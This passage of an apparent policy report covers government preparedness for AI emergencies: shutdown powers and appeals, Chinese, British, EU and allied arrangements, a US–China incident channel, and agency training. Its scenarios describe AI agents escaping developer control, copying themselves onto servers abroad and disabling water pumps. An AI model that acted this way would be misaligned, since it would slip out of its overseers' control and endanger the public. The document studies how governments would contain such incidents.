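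A law that lets officials stop a dangerous model could also help them punish a company that has displeased them. Opponents of broad powers gained an example in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called this an overstep that would show other companies what the government is willing to do to them.

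Commerce's June order raised the same suspicion. When the president signed his AI security order that month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said the administration was not "picking winners and losers". Ten days later, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials may have had evidence that justified treating Anthropic differently, but they published none.

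Broad powers also tend to outlast their original purpose. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how a law for mobilising industry in wartime became a general tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives a recent example. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, when militants were holding American hostages. The hostages came home in 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency every year for decades.

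Even a well-meant shutdown harms more than the company. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, writes that hospitals and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, and expects careful buyers to spread their work over several suppliers. That would take business from American developers, but it would also leave hospitals better prepared for the next outage. Lawfare reports that the order made America's power over cloud services a more urgent question for Europe and others. Companies may also report fewer flaws if they think a report could lead to a shutdown.

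Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different powers. A responder needs someone to stop particular AI agents immediately, which requires much less authority than deciding which models a company may sell. Congress could grant the power to stop agents without granting power over sales.

### Time limits, review and appeals

The usual safeguard is a time limit. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner, but the president can veto its resolution, so in practice ending one takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

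Neither limit would have restrained the June order, because Commerce lifted it on 30 June, before 30 days had passed, and export controls don't depend on an emergency declaration. Reforms limited to declared emergencies would not cover the one power that officials have used to take an AI model offline.

Maldonado wants any such order to come with written notice, a chance for the company to respond and fix the problem, deadlines and a route of appeal. In this case, the government presented its evidence verbally and settled the dispute in private letters, so other developers still don't know what triggered the shutdown or what ended it. She also wants officials to try narrower measures first, like the eventual settlement, which restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American institutions. She argues that before restricting an American model, officials should show that attackers can't get the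 same ability from an open-weight or foreign one.

These rules suit a model with a dangerous flaw, where a few days' discussion may be affordable. They would be too slow for agents that are already shutting down pumps. A law could deal with this by matching the safeguards to the harm that a mistaken order would do, for example like this:

| Order | Who could issue it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records and say whether these agents are yours | A duty officer | Officials may use the answer only for the response |
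| Suspend named accounts or servers | A senior official | Ends after 72 hours unless a judge extends it |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | A cabinet member, in writing | Hearing within 72 hours, and a public report to Congress within 30 days |

A mistaken order of the first kind wastes an hour of a company's time, so companies need little protection against it. A mistaken order of the second kind could interrupt an innocent customer's business for a weekend, and the government should pay for the loss. For the third kind, the hearing would come after the shutdown. If this rule had applied in June, Commerce would have had to defend its evidence to a judge by 5.21 p.m. on Monday 15 June, more than two weeks before it lifted the order.

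Congress would also need to review how officials use the smaller orders, because repeated 72-hour suspensions could harm a company as much as one long suspension. A yearly count of orders, extensions and reversals would help expose this pattern without revealing how any attack worked.

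## How do other countries prepare, and could states act together?

American officials can't search a laboratory's records in London or order a company in Hangzhou to shut down a server. If AI agents spread across borders, the response will depend partly on what other governments have prepared and whether they warn each other.

### What does China's emergency plan order?

In February 2025, the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI.

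The plan's full text, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), supports a more modest reading. It mentions AI security once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes plant pests, food safety and unusual financial activity. It orders departments to share what they find and look for early signs of trouble, but it doesn't define AI emergencies as a category or put any agency in charge of them.

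Responsibility depends instead on the kind of harm. The examples in the last column are illustrations and don't come from the plan.

| Type of emergency | Who coordinates | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents and natural disasters | Ministry of Emergency Management | An agent mishandles the controls of a chemical plant |
| Cyber, data and information security incidents | Central cyberspace office | Agents break into banks |
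| Public health emergencies | National Health Commission | Somebody releases a virus designed with AI |
| Crime, terrorism and unrest | Ministry of Public Security | A terrorist group uses automated drones |

Several general orders in the plan would help in an AI emergency. Local officials must immediately report any event that could become serious, even if it doesn't yet meet the criteria, and must decisively raise the level of response for events that are improbable but very dangerous. Both rules would have suited the Medicare breach, which looked minor to the staff who first read about it. All emergency teams at the scene obey a single command, whereas an American coordination group can't give orders to its member agencies. Authorities can also requisition property and halt production.

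If pumps failed in four Chinese cities, officials would probably convene quickly under these rules. The rules would be less useful on the second day, when the agents were changing their methods faster than anyone could issue advice. The plan leaves detailed triggers and procedures to separate plans for each type of emergency, and it has no steps for containing an AI agent.

The system also depends on honest reports from local officials. The plan forbids late, false or concealed reports, but it also holds local leaders responsible for how they handle an emergency, which gives them a reason to hide one. In 2003 officials in Beijing concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak for weeks, and an unexplained computer fault would be easier to hide.

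### China's guidelines for AI companies

In September 2025, TC260, China's cyber-security standards committee, published more specific emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and assign each incident one of four severity levels, based on factors such as the importance of the service and the size of the losses. This gave China a common scale for AI incidents. A year later, American agencies postponed developing their own.

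The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They cover AI-generated cyber-attacks, tampering with models, and many problems with what a model writes. Like the American practices of October 2026, they are advice for companies and don't assign roles in a national response.

In a paper first released in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues want China to add more rules for catastrophic risks. Developers would have to adopt "frontier safety policies", which commit them in advance to particular protections if a model becomes dangerously capable. Regulators already require providers to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion, and to assess them before release. Under the proposal, regulators would withhold registration from a company that had no such policy or failed tests for catastrophic risk.

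This would mostly strengthen the first two phases. The researchers compare their approach to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest suspending access to dangerous models and to the hardware an AI would need to copy itself. Suspending access to a model works poorly for China in particular, because many of its leading models are open-weight.

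Voluntary promises have also been weak so far. Three Chinese companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but by December 2025 none had done so, and neither had five of the 17 other signatories. Anthropic, which had published a framework, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

China had a small real-world test of its preparedness in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and important business data. Within weeks, regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government offices, without needing new bodies or powers. But OpenClaw's users had good reason to cooperate because they wanted to keep their data, and the authorities didn't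 have to find an agent that was hiding.

Official language has since become more urgent. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In early November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control. These statements are better evidence than the 2025 list that senior officials worry about catastrophic risk. But they are only statements, and a law could take years.

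### How would Britain respond?

British ministers manage national emergencies through COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Under the government's crisis manual, the Amber Book (April 2025), one department leads on each kind of emergency, and COBR brings departments together when an emergency is too large or covers too many areas for one department to handle. If AI agents stopped water pumps and opened electricity breakers, the environment department would lead on water and the energy department on power. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would coordinate the technical response.

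The UK's NCSC grades cyber incidents from category 6 up to category 1, a national emergency that ministers manage through COBR. In the year to August 2025 it handled 204 incidents that it considered nationally significant, about four a week, up from 89 the year before. None was a national emergency, but the increase shows how quickly a team could run out of spare capacity, and it came before AI agents had reached their present abilities.

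Britain's AI Security Institute is also an unusually strong source of technical advice, and it has agreements with the main developers. It could help COBR judge how dangerous a model was and what might stop it. But the institute is a research body inside a government department and cannot order a company to withdraw a model. Its staff would also need a way into COBR's meetings. Australia's AI safety institute learnt of the Medicare breach nine days after the warning email arrived.

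The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wide powers to make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious harm, such as disruption to water, energy or communications. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government used these powers even during the pandemic. The powers probably cover a data centre in Slough, but ministers would have to ask the developer or the American government to act on a model that runs in Virginia.

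The UK's National Risk Register helps organisations choose which emergencies to prepare for. The January 2025 edition covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as a cyber-attack on the power grid. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe, and it analysed chronic risks separately in July 2025. This approach makes sense for an attack in which AI is only a faster tool, but it fits less well for a control incident, in which responders have to stop the AI itself and there may be no attacker.

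The Amber Book and the register are general documents, and neither includes a procedure for containing AI agents. Officials may have unpublished plans that do.

### How would the European Union respond?

In June 2025, EU governments adopted a non-binding blueprint for managing cyber crises. It applies to large-scale incidents, which EU law defines as those that exceed one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affect at least two member states. Pump failures in Belgium and the Netherlands would qualify whether a gang, a state or a stray AI agent caused them.

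The EU coordinates its response to cyber crises at three levels. National technical teams exchange evidence through one network, and the officials who manage cyber crises coordinate through another, called EU-CyCLONe. Ministers and ambassadors make political decisions through the Council's crisis arrangements. Nobody at any level can command a member state's responders, because national security remains a national responsibility. The structure is good at spreading warnings to all 27 member states, but each state has to act on them itself.

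The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Britain lacks this power. Independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. For high-risk AI products, national authorities can order a withdrawal and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

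These market-regulation powers suit a model that turns out to have a dangerous flaw, and developers must report serious incidents to the same office. But 15 working days is three weeks, and the fictional attack on the utilities lasted little more than one. Withdrawing a product from the market also doesn't stop attackers from running copies they already have. The blueprint and the Act should therefore be used together. Cyber officials would manage the damage while the AI Office dealt with the developer, and somebody should set up contact between them before an attack begins. The officials who played ministers in RAND's three European exercises made a similar request when they called for agreed escalation thresholds.

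### Allied doctrine and the network of AI institutes

NATO's members have agreed principles for their own use of AI, including that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance published a joint doctrine for cyber operations in January 2020, years before AI agents could carry out an intrusion by themselves. Since 2014 its members have accepted that a cyber-attack could trigger the mutual defence clause, which they would decide case by case.

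None of this settles what allies should do if an agent from an American company breaks into a Dutch hospital. The break-in wouldn't be an armed attack, and the most useful help would be a copy of the agent's records. The Medicare breach was such a case between two close allies, and the warning came in an email from a company to a public inbox.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) share intelligence and often publish cyber-security advice together. In May 2025, for example, several of their agencies issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. This advice covers prevention, but their public guidance does not include a shared plan for responding to AI agents.

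Ten members founded a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. They compare methods and test models together. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As the new name reflects, its work is far from crisis response. China is not a member. China's counterpart to the institutes is an association of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the association's relationship with the government and its ability to test models as open questions.

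Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests using the network in emergencies. Allied institutes would form teams of technical experts who could cross borders to diagnose a threat, as health experts do during an outbreak. This looks achievable because the experts already know each other. But governments would first have to agree on whether a British tester may read an American company's records, and on who pays if the advice is wrong.

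### Does the US–China channel work yet?

The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents at the Washington summit on 25 September 2026. They also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two countries had already held the first conversation as part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

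Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China channel was for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

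Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a general agreement on safety. Bessent said both leaders wanted people to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" could mean approving every shot or only switching the weapon on, so the statement does little to settle how much human control there would be in a confrontation between the two navies.

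On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place. As of early December, the channel is an agreement between two presidents, and there is no public sign that either side has staffed it.

Older hotlines show why the staffing matters. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying only to help a damaged American ship. Without the message, Soviet officers could have seen the flight as an intervention in the war. China has been less willing to talk at such moments. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down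 a Chinese balloon.

A hotline for AI incidents would be most useful in the first hours, when each side might mistake an accident for an attack. The people on duty would need permission to answer calls factually without waiting for their leaders to decide how to respond.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments should draft agreements now, so that they are ready when a crisis makes leaders willing to sign. The drafters would settle the main obligations, their wording and how states would carry them out. The text would be in modules, so that governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would handle enforcement. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the cost, until they adopt the text.

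Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases that warm the climate. Negotiators had a draft years before governments agreed on it. That supports drafting early, but governments did not have to use the amendment within hours.

Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison. In the early 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew up voluntary guidelines on how states should report accidents and help each other. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Diplomats turned the guidelines into treaties over the summer, and states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September.

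The table compares the convention with what the two governments have made public about their AI channel.

| Question | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What must a state report? | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | A "serious incident", with no public definition |
| How fast? | At once | Promptly |
| Who receives it? | Affected states and the IAEA, through contacts available at all hours | The other government, through an unnamed office |
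| What must it contain? | Time, place, nature and, as they become known, cause, likely course and protective measures | Nothing specified in public |

The convention has worked unevenly. Japan reported to the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, although the agency's head pressed for faster and more detailed information. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported a source. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible.

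A treaty can make honest governments quicker and better organised, but it can't force a reluctant one to disclose an accident. Disclosure would be even harder to secure for AI. Radiation drifts across borders, where neighbours can measure it, so a government that hides a nuclear accident risks exposure within days. A stray AI agent may leave only a few odd requests on a server, as one did in Australia, so a convention for AI would depend more on what the operator notices and chooses to report.

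It could still copy the convention's practical parts, starting with a named contact and a short list of facts. It could also borrow the principle in the EU's code of practice that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The two governments might agree on a one-page text covering these points in the next round of talks, whereas a global treaty would take far longer. China's foreign ministry says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but it also wants to keep talking to Washington, according to *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (Wu and Feng, 2026).

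### Should a government warn its rival?

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its AI agents have copied themselves onto servers in several countries, including China. Warning China would let Chinese engineers shut down the copies there, which might otherwise spread again after being removed elsewhere. But the warning would also reveal to Beijing that the laboratory's controls had failed, and perhaps which American systems the agents had entered.

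Let *H* be the harm that the agents will do at home if nobody contains them, and *q* the amount by which the rival's help raises the chance of containing them. Let *R* be the harm from a conflict if the rival finds the agents first and assumes an attack, and *d* the amount by which a warning lowers the chance of such a conflict. Let *C* be the harm from any weaknesses the warning reveals. The government should warn the rival when *qH* + *dR* is greater than *C*.

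As an invented example, suppose *H* is $50 billion, *q* is 0.1 and *C* is $8 billion. Help with containment is then worth *qH*, or $5 billion, which is less than *C*, so officials who consider only that benefit will not send a warning. But if *R* is $100 billion and a warning makes a mistaken conflict 5 percentage points less likely, that is worth another $5 billion. The total of $10 billion exceeds *C* and justifies the warning. Officials who treat a warning purely as a request for help will therefore send too few.

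They can also lower *C*. Chinese engineers would need the time, the affected addresses and a way to recognise and stop the agents. They wouldn't need to know how the agents got out or which American utilities had weak defences. If a carefully written warning cut *C* to 3, containment alone would justify sending it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, similarly thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

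Trust is the harder problem, and *d* depends on it. A state whose spies have just been caught could falsely claim to have lost control of an AI agent, so a suspicious government might mistake a genuine warning for a cover story. In that case *d* could be zero or negative. A false warning could also trick a rival into disconnecting healthy systems.

The receiving government can test a warning to some extent. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it follows an accusation. It is also more believable if it includes a working method of stopping the agents, because an attacker would rarely want to reveal one. The receiver should try the method on a few isolated machines first.

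A government has good reason to say less about an attack that a rival may have ordered. It can ask whether the rival recognises the activity without revealing its own detection methods, and keep protecting its networks while it waits. That call would be easier to make and to believe if the two governments had already exchanged dozens of routine notices about minor incidents over the same line.

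## What training, staff and planning would be needed, and would they work?

A hotline is only useful if the person who answers it can tell whether an AI agent has really gone astray or whether that claim is a cover for spying. The main American proposals all aim to put more people with that knowledge in place before a crisis, but they differ on which part of government should have them.

### What the main proposals would build

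In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a new AI emergency preparedness office. Its staff would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president's advisers. Government auditors would work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The plans would include simple flowcharts and phone numbers, like the Transportation Department's guidebook for accidents involving hazardous materials. One model for the office was the White House's pandemic preparedness office, which Congress created after Covid-19. By mid-2025 that office had lost almost all its staff, so creating an office doesn't guarantee that it will be staffed when an emergency comes.

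*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building on existing institutions. Its recommendations cover situational awareness (knowing what new models can do), agile policymaking (changing the rules quickly if officials learn something alarming) and incident response (containing the damage if that fails). The government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), would be the technical lead. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would write "policy playbooks" listing the government's legal powers for each kind of danger.

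The think tank also estimated that the testing centre would need $59.2 million a year, about six times its present budget. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 staff at $342,000 each including overheads, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Filling the posts could still be difficult. In 2025 the highest salary in the relevant part of NIST's budget was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

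Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders should prepare for AI crises whether or not they expect rapid progress. They point out that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those events might take. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't help a planner choose which of dozens of possible crises to prepare for.

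A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology suggests where to start. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The gaps they named most often were speed of response (59%), law and regulation (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). Respondents also said that no institution had a way to act on a warning that AI was escaping control. The survey used a convenience sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported it, so the percentages may not hold for officials in general. Still, agencies can work on their speed and coordination without waiting for Congress.

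### One year at a mid-sized agency

Suppose a national water agency has 2,000 staff and advises several hundred local utilities. It might train its people as follows (all figures are illustrative).

| Who | Number | What they learn | Hours each per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2,000 | What odd behaviour by an AI agent looks like, and whom to tell | 0.5 |
| Duty officers | 12 | Rating an incident, connecting separate reports, reaching developers at night | 24 |
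| Technical responders | 20 | Saving an agent's records, cutting off its access, restoring systems | 80 |
| Directors | 10 | When to order a shutdown, which laws apply, when to stand down | 12 |

The total is 3,008 hours, more than half of it for the 20 responders. The half-hour for everyone may bring the most benefit for the time spent. It might have helped the staff at Services Australia who first read about the Medicare breach.

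The agency also needs to practise. A duty officer would ring the emergency contacts once a month at an unannounced hour, and the responders would spend half a day each quarter finding and removing a harmless test agent from a copy of the network.

| Months | Planning | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Directors decide who may disconnect which systems | A table-top exercise and a first skills test for responders |
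| April to June | Staff fix what failed and sign agreements to borrow engineers | Two utilities practise running their pumps by hand |
| July to September | Duty officers revise the contact list and the rules for rating incidents | A two-day exercise with the utilities and an AI developer, starting without warning |
| October to December | Outside reviewers check the fixes, and directors set next year's budget | Staff repeat whatever they failed, and hold a table-top exercise in which the cause turns out to be a faulty update |

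The agency can get some of this from CISA, which offers ready-made table-top packages and help with planning exercises. But the agency should rewrite the scenarios often. At the pace METR has measured, the AI agents in a scenario written in January would have about a tenth of the time horizon of real agents by December.

The practice would take the agency's staff about 1,500 hours. Practice and training together would equal 2.7 full-time jobs, and two permanent organisers would bring the total to 4.7. At CNAS's rate of $342,000 a job, which is generous for ordinary staff, the programme would cost about $1.6 million a year, or $800 for each member of staff. This excludes equipment and the utilities' own time. A single agency could afford this, and it would probably be harder to bring ten directors together twice a year.

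### Borrowing engineers in a crisis

The water agency can't afford to employ people who understand how the newest models work internally, and most of them work for AI companies. It would have to borrow them and settle the terms beforehand, because security clearances alone can take months. The agreement should also cover who pays, who is liable for mistakes, and what a borrowed engineer may see. For example, an OpenAI employee shouldn't read Anthropic's confidential records, but could safely help a utility search its own network.

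Specialists may also be unavailable when the agency needs them. Suppose it needs six at once and each person on its list has a 50% chance of being free. With 12 names, six would be free on average, but the chance of getting at least six is only 61%. The agency needs 18 names to raise the chance to 95%. Even this is optimistic, because a large AI emergency would keep many of the specialists busy at the same time, especially those at the company whose model was involved. The list should therefore include people from universities, security firms and independent evaluators such as METR.

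Estonia has used a similar arrangement for more than a decade. Its volunteer defence league has a cyber unit whose members keep their ordinary jobs and train together, so the government already knows them before an emergency.

### How to check that people learnt something

Training records usually show who attended, but West and Gologorsky suggest measuring what people can do by giving them comparable technical tests over time. In their example, an analyst scores 50% in four hours on the first day and 75% in three hours on day 25. The second test has to be new but equally hard, or the analyst may only be remembering the answers. West and Gologorsky also say that exercises revealed that their own reporting process left out some of the people who needed to know about an incident.

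Organisations need a similar test. After an exercise, the people responsible for each lesson mark it as done, but it should count as closed only when somebody who didn't make the fix has seen it work. Suppose the water agency records 40 lessons in its first exercise and managers report 30 of them complete, but only 21 of those 30 fixes work in the next drill. Relying on the managers' reports would overstate the agency's progress by almost half.

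National exercises are too rare to be the only check on preparedness. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) covers the ninth exercise in a series that began in 2006, so they have been a little over two years apart on average. Smaller drills are needed in between.

Real AI incidents also need to be investigated, and CNAS recommends a way to review them and learn from them. The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had part-time members and no power to demand documents. It had completed three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025, during an inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telephone companies. The proposed AI board would have full-time members and subpoena power.

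### Have plans worked in other emergencies?

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" and concluded that they had no chance of working, and that their real function was to reassure the public and the organisations that wrote them. The idea came to him in Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. He recalls in an essay for the University of Chicago Press that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

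Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for almost three months. BP's spill plan for the region listed walruses among the local wildlife, so presumably nobody had read it with the Gulf in mind. Guillén (2001) praised Clarke's book as well researched and balanced, but Clarke chose nearly unmanageable emergencies, so his cases can't show how often plans fail. They do suggest asking whether anyone has ever carried out the most important step of any AI plan.

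A plan can also fail because nobody finishes it. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed for Hurricane Pam, a fictional, slow-moving Category 3 storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, much as the exercise had predicted, and killed more than 1,800 people by the usual count. Senator Susan Collins said that the federal emergency agency, FEMA, had cut the exercise's funding, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). As a result, the planners left out the evacuation and simulated a milder storm than they had intended. They postponed a follow-up session until July 2005 and produced no further planning documents before Katrina.

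The U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), which drew on 22 hearings and more than 838,000 pages of documents, found that the Hurricane Pam exercise had put officials at every level on notice. The committee also thought Louisiana should have given more consideration to filling the funding gaps itself. A House committee concluded that "lessons thought to be learned were somehow not implemented", as quoted in CNN's *Here's what we need to do to prevent another pandemic* (2021).

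State and local officials told senators that they had put some of Pam's ideas into practice and that this had reduced the harm. But the most successful part of the response came from experience with a real hurricane. After terrible traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, Louisiana rewrote its plan for turning incoming motorway lanes into outgoing ones. The new plan helped more than a million people drive out of the New Orleans area before Katrina. There was no comparable plan for people without cars, and many of them were trapped.

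### Did preparedness scores predict Covid-19 deaths?

Covid-19 let researchers compare many countries at once. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their laboratories, laws, plans and health systems. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. Both later had very high death tolls. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

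A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries to look for a general pattern, adjusting for differences such as the age of the population. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people everywhere to Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 40%.

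The following year, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. Poor countries tend to have low scores, but they also have young populations and leave many deaths unrecorded, so they can look more successful than they were. After the researchers corrected for both problems, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers worked for an organisation that had helped create the index, but the corrections are reasonable. Preparation probably improves a country's chances somewhat, but a high score doesn't mean that a particular government will use the capacity it has.

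Britain had also rehearsed for a flu pandemic, in a 2016 exercise called Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 lessons, but the National Audit Office found that the government had fully dealt with only eight by June 2020. Officials had moved some of the staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

South Korea did better. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, legislators let regulators approve medical tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, health officials held a table-top exercise about a family who came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. COVID-19 reached the country in January, and regulators approved the first commercial test about two weeks later.

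Where plans worked, governments had done more than write them. Louisiana had redesigned its traffic routes, and South Korea had a new law and a testing method. In both places, somebody had the authority to use these measures, and the people involved had practised recently. After the Pam and Cygnus exercises, officials knew what was wrong, but money or staff went to other work. Both successes followed a recent disaster, so fear and first-hand experience may have mattered more than the exercises did.

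The Medicare breach and the other incidents of 2026 are the nearest AI equivalents to Ivan and MERS. They did little damage, but ministers still remember them, which gives agencies an unusually good chance to get money for fixes. A government that waits a few years may be much less willing to pay for the same fixes.

### Would general resilience be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI needs an emergency system of its own. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly people put it to use. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill, which would give institutions time to adapt.

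They also think that many of the best defences depend little on the model. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure, so they prefer resilience. They support early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. The Hoover Institution similarly recommends reducing technological surprise and making the country more resilient and adaptive.

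The writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that expects rapid progress, published a reply that July. They argued that people were already using AI for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve it, and that nothing guarantees a slow pace. This is clearest for attackers, since a criminal gang has no procurement rules or safety board. Government is slower, and a federal regulation typically takes two to three years to write. In the 180 days between President Trump's first AI order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan it commissioned, the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% of respondents expected AI systems resembling AGI by 2032. That forecast may be wrong, but an agency planning around it would have about six annual budgets left to prepare.

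Events since then support part of each view. Agents have improved too quickly for a plan that officials revise every few years. But ordinary patching and routine review did much to limit the harm from the incidents of 2026. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several leading members of the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on, including that governments should build the capacity to understand what is happening inside the AI industry.

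The water agency therefore doesn't need to settle the argument before it starts. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the agency will still have accurate phone numbers, pumps that staff can run by hand and directors who know who may order a shutdown, all of which would help in a flood. It would have wasted what it spent on scenarios about AI agents and agreements to borrow engineers, but that is a small part of the cost. The disagreement matters much more for drastic measures, such as a power to withdraw models from the market, because those do real damage if the danger never comes.

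### Does treating AI as a security matter favour secrecy?

Some critics object to giving this work to security institutions at all. In 1998, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the general problem, which they called securitisation. Once leaders present something as a threat to survival, they can justify secrecy and unusual powers that the public would otherwise reject. With AI, critics fear officials will treat every risk as a race against China and neglect accidents, fraud and allies' interests.

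Hurricane Katrina gives this worry some support. After the September 11 attacks, the United States moved FEMA into a new department that concentrated on terrorism. Of the more than 200 homeland security exercises listed in 2004, only two were hurricane drills, according to PBS (2006). PBS links this focus on terrorism to FEMA's failure during Katrina the next year.

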